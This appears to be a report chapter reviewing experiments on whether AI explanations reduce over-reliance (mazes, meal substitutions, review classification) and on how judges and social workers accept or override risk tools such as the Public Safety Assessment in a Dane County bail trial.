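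## Why explanations sometimes reduce over-reliance and often do not

In the experiments on patrols, reoffending and parole, explanations did little to help people catch a tool's errors. The best evidence that they can help comes from a task far from police work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which 731 online workers solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They argue that people check an AI's answer when checking is worth the effort, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easier. Their argument also accounts for many of the failures, because most explanations do not make checking easier.

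### Five experiments with mazes

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. The AI recommended an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw an explanation, a coloured line from the start to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. During practice but not during the test, participants learned whether their answers were right.

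The first experiment varied how hard the maze was. Half of the 340 participants saw only the recommended exit and half also saw the line. Within each half, some people solved small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), and the others solved large ones (50 by 50).

In the second experiment, the researchers made the explanation harder to use. They gave another 170 people the AI's path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze and compared them with the people who had seen the line.

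In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The table shows the estimated effects on over-reliance. A negative number means people accepted fewer wrong exits.

| Change | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of small ones, no explanation | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Line added, small mazes | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
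| Line added, medium mazes | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Line added, large mazes | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Line instead of words, medium mazes | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
| Line instead of words, large mazes | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| Line added, large mazes with a bonus | −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

The estimates appear to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, −1.74 means that the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 5.7. Someone who would accept half of the wrong exits in large mazes without the line would accept about 15% of them with it. The effect was even larger in the bonus experiment, which used new participants.

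People were also more accurate on the large mazes when they saw the line, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. This suggests that people had not just become suspicious of every answer, which would have lowered their accuracy because the AI was right four times in five.

The third experiment tested how far over-reliance could fall. On large mazes, 16 new participants saw a line that stopped at the wall, and 15 saw a line that turned blue after crossing one. Nobody in the blue-line group accepted a wrong exit. However, the blue line made it almost explicit that the AI was wrong, and a real tool that could detect its own errors so reliably would not need a person to catch them. Each participant in that group also probably saw only three wrong recommendations.

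The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the recommended exit and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a line showing the path in medium mazes than in small ones, and 19 more for the line than for a written description of the path. People valued an explanation more when it saved them more work, although 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

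Vasconcelos and colleagues say that the line made no difference in small mazes, but the interval for that result is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in large mazes. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a difference of 1.6 between the two effects, with a range from about −0.6 to 3.7. Because that range includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the line helped more in large mazes than in small ones, though it clearly helped in large ones. People also accepted far fewer wrong exits in small mazes to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

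The comparison between the line and the written path is not fully randomised either, because the researchers recruited the written-path group after the first experiment. Differences between the two sets of recruits could explain some of the effect, though probably not all of it.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues base their account on behavioural economics. A person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, or accept the answer unchecked. People weigh the effort of engaging against the risk of accepting an error, not necessarily consciously, and choose whichever option seems more worthwhile.

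A simple rule captures the main idea. It simplifies their account and is not a formula that they propose or tested. A person checks an output when

p × d × L > c,

where

- p is the chance, as the person sees it, that the output is wrong;
- d is the chance that checking would reveal the error if there is one;
- L is the cost of an uncaught error to the person deciding;
- c is the cost of checking, in time and effort.

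The left side is the loss the person can expect to avoid by checking. Without an explanation, checking the AI's exit means solving the maze, so c rises with the size of the maze and people accept more wrong exits. The line lowers c because following a line is easier than searching for a path. The written path lowers c much less because people have to trace each step on the maze. An unplanned analysis found no difference between the written path and no explanation. The larger bonus raises L.

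The experiment's basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes. A participant who thought the AI was wrong one time in five, and was sure to find any error, could expect to gain 0.2 cents by checking when the bonus was 1 cent, or about half a second's pay. With a 50-cent bonus, the expected gain was 10 cents, or half a minute's pay. But L must include more than money, because the line also reduced over-reliance in the first experiment, where nobody got a bonus. Some participants said they enjoyed the puzzles, and many people dislike being wrong.

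### A detective with a lead

Suppose a tool compares a new burglary with old case files and names a man as a likely suspect. The detective can pursue him immediately or first spend an hour reading the old files to check the lead. She thinks one lead in ten is wrong and that reading the files would expose half of the wrong ones. Pursuing the wrong man would waste ten hours.

Without an explanation, checking would save her an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 hours. Checking takes an hour, so she pursues the man without doing it. The table shows how three explanations could change this.

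| | p | d | L (hours) | p × d × L | c (hours) | Checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | No |
| Cites the page that links the cases | 0.10 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Lists convincing general reasons | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | No |
| Cites the page and lists convincing reasons | 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.1 | No |

A page reference directs her to the statement in which a witness described the burglar's van. She can read it in six minutes, and she is more likely to notice a mistake because she knows where to look. If 10 of 100 leads are wrong, she will now catch eight of those 10 on average.

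General reasons, such as "the timing and location fit his pattern", make her more confident without making the lead easier to check. The last row is more troubling because the page reference is still there, but the reasons have made her so confident that six minutes seems too long. An explanation can therefore make an error easy to find and also make someone too confident to look for it.

L is the loss to the detective alone. If the man spends a night in a cell and loses his job, most of the harm falls on him. If she counted that harm as equal to another 90 hours of her own time, the expected saving would rise to 5 hours, and checking would be worthwhile even without an explanation. Police may therefore check too little even when everyone acts sensibly from their own point of view.

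Checking can also cause under-reliance, because the detective may misread the file and drop a good lead. Suppose she drops one in ten of the correct leads she checks and loses ten hours each time. She would then lose an average of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 hours per lead, which is more than the 0.8 hours she saves by catching errors with the page reference. An explanation can therefore make her decisions worse if it makes checking quick but unreliable.

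The rule covers only people who fail to look at the evidence. The ethics article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls this failure weak automation bias, as opposed to strong automation bias, in which people follow a system despite knowing of evidence against it. A detective who reads the statement, sees that the van was a different colour and still pursues the man has already checked the evidence, so making it easier to check would not help her.

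### Explanations that raise confidence without making checking easier

Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. None reduced the errors people made by relying too heavily on the system, and some increased those errors. With explanations, however, people finished faster and often made more accurate decisions, and they found the task no more or less demanding.

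These findings can all be true, as in the invented example at the start. If the system is usually right, accepting more of its outputs raises both accuracy and over-reliance, and saves time. Vered and colleagues conclude that explanations were beneficial overall, though the benefits depended heavily on the context. That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is average accuracy and speed, but less so if the person is employed to catch the system's errors.

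Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran a larger test with 1,626 participants across three tasks. People judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered the law-school admission questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In earlier studies the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so explanations could look helpful merely by making people follow the AI more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases in which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law-school questions.

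All participants with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument for the recommended answer.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Accuracy was 89% when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks. On both the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

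The materials help to show why. Reading a whole review takes only seconds, so highlights saved little effort. They could even lower d, making an error harder to find. If the first sentence praises the beer and the last one condemns it, a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop there. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone as the book's explanations of the right ones. To find the flaw in such an argument, a participant had to do much of the reasoning needed to answer the question.

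Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw its explanation did about 5 percentage points better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, and that participants could learn to rely on the AI less because they found out after each review whether they were right. In terms of the rule, this feedback would have raised p. This account came after the results, but it fits participants' reports that they ignored the AI most often on book reviews.

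The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, as intended. But people can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

An explanation can raise confidence without containing anything useful. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommender system almost as much as real ones. This does not always happen, since the written path through the maze did not increase over-reliance. Experience does not always protect people from over-reliance either. In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, reviewed by Nourani and colleagues, explanations helped people who were less familiar with the task but led to automation bias among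 those who knew it better.

### Making people think first

People may fail to use explanations because they hardly read them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely study each recommendation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. In terms of the rule, they use one value of p for every case. The researchers therefore tested cognitive forcing, designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer.

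In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The AI was right about which ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of four possible replacements.

Some participants saw the recommendation and explanation at once, either with or without a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Others worked with one of three forcing designs:

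- they made their own choice before seeing the AI's;
- they waited 30 seconds before the AI's answer appeared;
- they saw the AI's answer only if they clicked a button.

The table shows what people did when the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove.

| | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

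Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points (p = .003), but people still chose the right ingredient only about half as often as people without AI. With both the removal and the replacement counted, over-reliance was 30% with explanations shown at once and 26% with forcing, which was not a significant difference.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. People removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that they did worse when it was right, rejecting about 33% of its correct choices with forcing and 28% without it. This rise in under-reliance was much smaller than the fall in over-reliance, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm.

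People did not clearly dislike being made to think. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. This could be because demanding designs put people off, or because people who trust an AI more make less effort to check it.

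Buçinca and colleagues also found that, on the full task, cognitive forcing significantly helped only people who said they enjoyed hard thinking. It helped the others almost as much when they were choosing which ingredient to remove.

All participants with AI help saw or could request explanations, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanations on over-reliance. It does show that the same explanation can have different effects depending on when and how people see it. The rule may explain why: someone who has already chosen an ingredient has done most of the checking, so comparing her choice with the AI's takes little extra effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest instead that forcing increases the time or effort needed to rely on the AI. For example, a 30-second wait reduces the time a person saves by accepting its answer.

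### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An explanation that faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer may help a developer repair the AI, but it doesn't show a user whether that answer is right.

Their two main examples both use highlighted text. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer. If it says a film review is positive and highlights the cheerful sentences, the reader still doesn't know whether the rest of the review is negative. So the form of an explanation doesn't determine whether it is useful.

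They sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and by whether people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone:

| | Number of tasks | Person and AI together beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation does not | 24 | 3, but the AI's answer without an explanation did as well |

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They could have unintentionally judged doubtful cases in favour of their theory. One of the five successes, a quiz experiment by Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber, is also uncertain, because Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed it as a case where the human-AI team did not beat the AI. Fok and Weld co-wrote that earlier paper as well.

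The maze study is one of the five successes, but it supports Fok and Weld's claim only if the claim is amended. Participants could verify the exit by tracing the written path until they found the wall, but the written path did no better than no explanation. Verification has to be easy as well as possible, which Fok and Weld acknowledge when they describe it as a matter of degree. It also has to take less effort than solving the problem from scratch, so an explanation helps little in a maze that a person can solve at a glance.

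The maze experiments were also unusually favourable to explanations, because the line crossed a wall if and only if the AI had chosen the wrong exit. Participants were therefore always right to reject an exit when its line crossed a wall. In general, a valid path confirms that an exit is correct, but an exit with an invalid path may still be correct because another path could reach it. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verification.

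Fok and Weld give two reasons why explanations often fail to expose an AI's mistakes in a useful way. One is that an AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. The other is that, outside the laboratory, an AI can be right for a wrong reason. Suppose the detective's tool names the true burglar but cites a statement about a different van. She checks the page, finds the mistake and drops the lead. The explanation has let her check the reason, but she has wrongly concluded that the answer is wrong too. Even if she realises that the answer could still be right, she has to investigate the burglary from the beginning, so the tool saves her no time.

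Checking an explanation also requires knowledge and time. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but a lay participant in the patrol experiment could not tell whether the army's control of a region was a good reason to send a patrol there. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of doctors who were too busy to use explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. A custody officer on a busy night may well want similar evidence.

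### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using Hedges' g, a standardized difference corrected for small samples. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). AI explanations made no significant difference to either result. The paper suggests that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

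This is good evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably improve performance. It is weaker evidence that explanations have no effect, because the analysis compares experiments with different tasks, tools and participants. If explanations help people with mazes but mislead them on law-school questions, the two effects can average to near zero. The analysis also measures performance, not over-reliance.

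One result does bear on who can catch errors. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The researchers illustrate this with one experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
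| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at telling when to trust the AI. This would help explain the poor results with risk scores, since lay people predict reoffending only a little better than chance.

A newer analysis by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) is more favourable. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

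The analysis does not establish a reversal for police tools. It excludes simple predictive models, which include most risk scores. The paper calls the comparison exploratory and warns that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Like the 2024 analysis, it does not show whether anyone caught more errors.

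In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review in *AI & Society*, Romeo and Conti (2026) conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They see more promise in getting people to engage with the advice, because greater effort to verify it has reduced complacency, and they recommend explanations that encourage independent checking. Their conclusion is consistent with the maze and meal experiments, although the detective example shows that more effort helps only if the check is likely to reveal something.

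### What officers can check in criminal justice

Police and court tools differ in how much an explanation could help someone verify the output. The examples in this table are invented.

| Output | Explanation | What an officer can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs show the same man | Both faces have a scar through the left eyebrow | Whether the scar is in both original photographs | Whether another man has a similar scar |
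| A man may be linked to an old burglary | A page number in a witness statement | Whether the page describes his van | Whether the witness was right |
| A prisoner is "high" risk | Five arrests, with case numbers | Whether all five arrests were his | Whether he will offend |
| A patrol should go to the station | Eight recent thefts there | Whether the eight thefts are on record | Whether a thief will come tonight |

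The scar and the witness statement are the cases most like the maze, because the output is about something that has already happened and the explanation points to evidence an officer can examine in minutes. But the check is again one-sided, and here it works better for rejecting an answer than for confirming it. If one man has an old scar and the other has never had one, they are different people, but two men who both have a scar may still be different people. An officer who treats a shared scar as proof has become more confident because of the explanation without having enough evidence.

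The officer also needs a source that is independent of the tool. A scar in a computer-enhanced picture may come from the enhancement, so she has to look at the original. She also can't rely on the tool's summary of the witness statement, because it could repeat the tool's mistake. An independent source is especially important when the explanation is a fluent one from a language model. A case number helps the custody sergeant only if he can use it to find the actual file.

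Forecasts are different because the event has not yet happened. The sergeant can verify the facts behind a "high" rating but not the rating itself. Suppose again that 30 of 100 men with this rating do not reoffend, and that in three of those cases the tool counted another man's arrests. If the sergeant checks every case number perfectly, he can find at most three of the 30 errors, so d is at most 0.1. Checking may still be worth a few minutes, since three men would otherwise spend a night in custody because of someone else's record.

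For the other 27, every fact in the explanation is correct, so d is zero and checking cannot be worthwhile, however little effort it takes or however high the stakes.

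## Judges and officers who override the tool

In real cases, judges reject risk tools' recommendations more often than concerns about automation bias would suggest. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges who saw a recommendation to demand cash bail declined to do so 48% of the time. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score simple enough to work out by hand, so complexity probably doesn't explain the rejections. The override rate alone doesn't show whether the judges relied on the tool too little, because that depends on how many of the rejected recommendations were right.

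### A score that anyone can add up

Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from past court data. A judge sees it at the first hearing after an arrest, when deciding on what terms to release someone before trial. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that dozens of jurisdictions, including three whole states, had adopted it.

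The PSA's inputs are the person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. Each input adds a whole number of points, and a published rule converts the total into a score from 1 to 6. The PSA produces one score for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing a court date, plus a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded the results.

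For illustration, a 21-year-old man with a pending charge and one earlier conviction for a minor offence might get 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. His total of 6 points might convert to a score of 4. Without the pending charge, he would have 3 points and perhaps a score of 3. Adding up the points for each factor gives a feature-based explanation, and recalculating without the pending charge gives a counterfactual one. Both are exact because the tool calculates the score from these points alone.

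The recommendation comes from a separate set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with local policy, state law and the county's resources. A judge who overrides it can accept that the man scores 4 but disagree with the county's policy that a 4 justifies cash bail. In that case, a better explanation of the score would not change her mind.

### How far the score moved the judges

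In Dane County, the judge at the first hearing chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The clerks numbered cases in order of arrival and prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers, so the assignment was as good as random (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age on which they were based.

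In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The table shows how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation, including cases where the judge never saw it.

| Recommendation | Match, score withheld | Match, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
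| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who were not shown the score still matched its recommendation 70% of the time, so most of the agreement among judges who saw it was not due to the score. Showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), eliminating a little under a fifth of disagreements. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report that judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time.

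The judges granted 705 signature bonds in each group. When they had the score, they demanded cash bail more often if the tool recommended it and less often if it did not, and the two changes cancelled out. A county that monitored only its total use of bail would have concluded that the judges ignored the tool.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, confirms the modest effect. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges granted a signature bond to 45% when they had the printout and 58% when they did not. In most of the cases that made up the difference, judges set bail of $500 or less instead. In the interim data, Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when judges had the score.

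Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. The score had no substantial effect on racial differences in judges' decisions.

### Whether the decisions got better

Accuracy is hard to measure because nobody knows how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

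Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still measure the change in errors, even though it cannot measure the error rate itself. The share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups, because the case numbers divided them at random. If judges with the score grant signature bonds to more of these people, they must be demanding bail from fewer of them. Therefore

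change in needless cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by no new crime).

Imai and colleagues' counts supply the figures:

| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by 1.1 points and needless cash bail by 0.7, so total errors fell by just under 2 points, with a rough 95% interval from a 9-point fall to a 6-point rise. After also adjusting for the details of each case, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the simple calculation is consistent with either a useful benefit or a harm of several points.

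They also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail, to see whether seeing the recommendation made judges better at choosing when to reject it. They found no clear improvement either.

This measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would otherwise commit a new crime, even if bail would not prevent it. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, judges with a perfect score could have prevented misbehaviour by only about five people in 100. This may be one reason why the full trial found no significant change in new crime (28% with the score and 27% without), missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues also suggest that the PSA classified risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing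 court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. They present both explanations as best guesses.

### The score without the judge

The trial gives some idea of what would have happened if the PSA alone had determined bail, though no court used it that way. In the group without printouts, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of them, the judge granted a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, so researchers know what those people did. In the other 89, the judge required cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results for the PSA that the data allow, using both groups to narrow the range.

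Even allowing for this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless cash bail than the judges did, and it would not have missed significantly fewer people who went on to commit a new crime. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judges did better than the tool if one needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. For white people and for women, the results were inconclusive throughout.

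The judges' frequent rejection of cash bail recommendations was therefore defensible on average, at least for anyone who takes needless bail seriously, but this does not show that each override was sound. A judge who rejected harsh recommendations at random would also have reduced needless bail, because the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working alone demanded it in 25%.

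Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the kinds of case in which judges should see the score. They concluded that judges should see it only when both six-point scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on, but this would have cut errors by only about one percentage point. They also tested a language model, Llama 3, as a replacement for the judge. They gave Llama 3, an open model that is now old, the same inputs as the PSA and required it to give a detailed reason for each decision. It too was harsher than the judges and made more errors.

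### Overrides in other courts

Other research on judges mostly uses court records, without random assignment. Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky is one example. Some studies compare people just above and below a score threshold, and others compare courts that adopted a tool at different times. These comparisons can be persuasive, but researchers must assume that nothing else separates the groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

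Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool introduced in Virginia in 2003 to identify offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Judges often departed from its recommendations, and its influence shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the decline reassuring about automation bias, because judges who were growing complacent would have followed the tool more. Their reasoning is fair for general compliance, but neither the Virginia trend nor the Dane County agreement rate measures over-reliance.

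Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion advice. In the simulation, sentences were shorter, fewer people went to prison, and reoffending rose slightly. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That rate is too low if judges imprisoned the more dangerous people for reasons the score did not include.

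Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine-learning model and bail records to make a stronger case against judges' unaided decisions. The judges they studied released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. The judges tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to be too strict with low-risk people who faced a serious one. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

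These results are compatible with the Dane County results. Kleinberg and colleagues' model combined many decision trees, while the PSA adds up a few points and passes them to a recommendation rule stricter than the local judges. Ignoring the model would probably have made judges' decisions worse, but ignoring the PSA's recommendations apparently did not. An override rate of 30% or 50% is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

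### Good and bad reasons for an override

An override can improve a decision when the judge has relevant information that the tool lacks. In Dane County, every judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and prosecutors sometimes described the arrest in more detail.

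Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested whether judges use such facts well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some of the 62 judges in the sample outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers then gathered extra details from case reports, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness and out-of-state addresses. Adding these details helped a statistical model predict the decisions of the better judges but made it worse at predicting those of the others.

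The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although an address does little to predict misconduct before trial. Both groups considered information beyond the score, and both could have given a reason that sounded sensible in court. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges, but it shows why a plausible reason is not enough to justify an override.

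An invented example shows what would be. A tool recommends release for 1,000 people, 30% of whom would be arrested again. Two judges each override it for 100 of them:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for detaining | Recent threats in the police report | Address in another state |
| Would have been arrested again | 55 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Detained needlessly | 45 | 70 |

Judge B's choices were no better than random selection. Judge A has found something that matters, but she still detains 45 people who would have caused no trouble. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The two judges override the tool at the same rate, so they differ only in their outcomes. In a real court, nobody could observe those outcomes, because both judges detained everyone concerned. Angelova and colleagues could make their comparison because the court assigned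 cases to judges at random.

Other overrides may reflect prejudice. In Virginia, a defendant's age, marital status and employment each predicted whether judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while black defendants received longer sentences relative to its advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the racial pattern as a possible sign of bias against an out-group. It is hard to think of a good reason for the pattern, though the judges may have known facts about the cases that the researchers did not.

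A judge who is lenient towards an offender with a job is not necessarily misjudging the risk. A sentence also has to reflect what the offender deserves and whether it will deter others. A risk score measures neither, so a judge may fully accept a high score and still impose a short sentence.

Explaining the score would help with some of these problems more than others. If the printout lists the PSA's inputs, a judge can see that they don't include the threats in the police report, which supports a justified override. She can also see that they don't include the address, and may treat that as an oversight. The explanation shows how the tool produced the score but doesn't test her reasons for overriding it. To correct Judge B, someone would have to tell her that people from other states return to court about as reliably as anyone else.

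### Why people discount a machine's advice

None of these overrides proves anti-automation bias, because a judge might have rejected the same advice from a colleague. Neither the Dutch police experiment nor the Dane County trial compared the tool with a human adviser. Older research suggests that human advice can carry great weight. Judges in a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni said they considered many factors in setting bail, but they actually relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

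For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 people in children's services in Britain and the United States who decide under time pressure whether a family needs attention. Their tools flagged or scored children at risk, or wrote a brief on each family. Nine people combined the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it in at least some respects, and one deferred to it. Some fell into more than one category.

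These numbers probably understate deference. Snow classified people by how they described their own behaviour, and the cockpit studies showed that pilots' descriptions of their behaviour can be far from what they do. The one person who deferred had first said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when she was given a case in which a child had five flags and she had seen no cause for concern, she said she would investigate at once. Five interviewees were also not yet using their tool, so their answers were hypothetical.

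People who ignored the tool often mentioned its mistakes. One had visited a school to discuss a child the tool had flagged as high risk, and learned that the child had died. Snow connects such stories with experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people were more likely to abandon an algorithm than a human adviser after seeing both make the same mistake.

Losing faith in a tool after an error can be reasonable. Suppose a social worker thinks a new tool is equally likely to be 90% accurate or 60% accurate. If its first output is wrong, the odds are 4 to 1 that its accuracy is 60%, because a tool that accurate makes four times as many errors as one that is 90% accurate. But if it was right 20 times in a row before the error, the odds are still more than 800 to 1 that its accuracy is 90%, and dropping it would be an overreaction. The flag on the child who had died is different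 because it suggests that the tool's records were out of date, a fault that will cause more errors until somebody fixes it.

Some people were defending their own judgement. They trusted what they saw on a home visit, such as an empty fridge or a parent who avoided eye contact, and doubted that a database could contain it. One said of her tool, "I just don't know that it's 100% accurate every time," although no social worker could meet that standard either. Among police, the retired Dutch officer who called AI in predictive policing "fundamentally wrong" opposed the practice itself, so showing him why the tool chose a particular hotspot was unlikely to win him over.

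Others wrongly believed that their tool used only old, fixed data or could not take written observations into account, when in fact it used regularly updated records and case notes. Explaining the tool's inputs could correct such mistakes. Snow found that people who combined the tool with their own judgement understood it better than those who ignored it. But colleagues with the same training on the same tool understood it very differently, and people who like a tool may take more trouble to learn about it.

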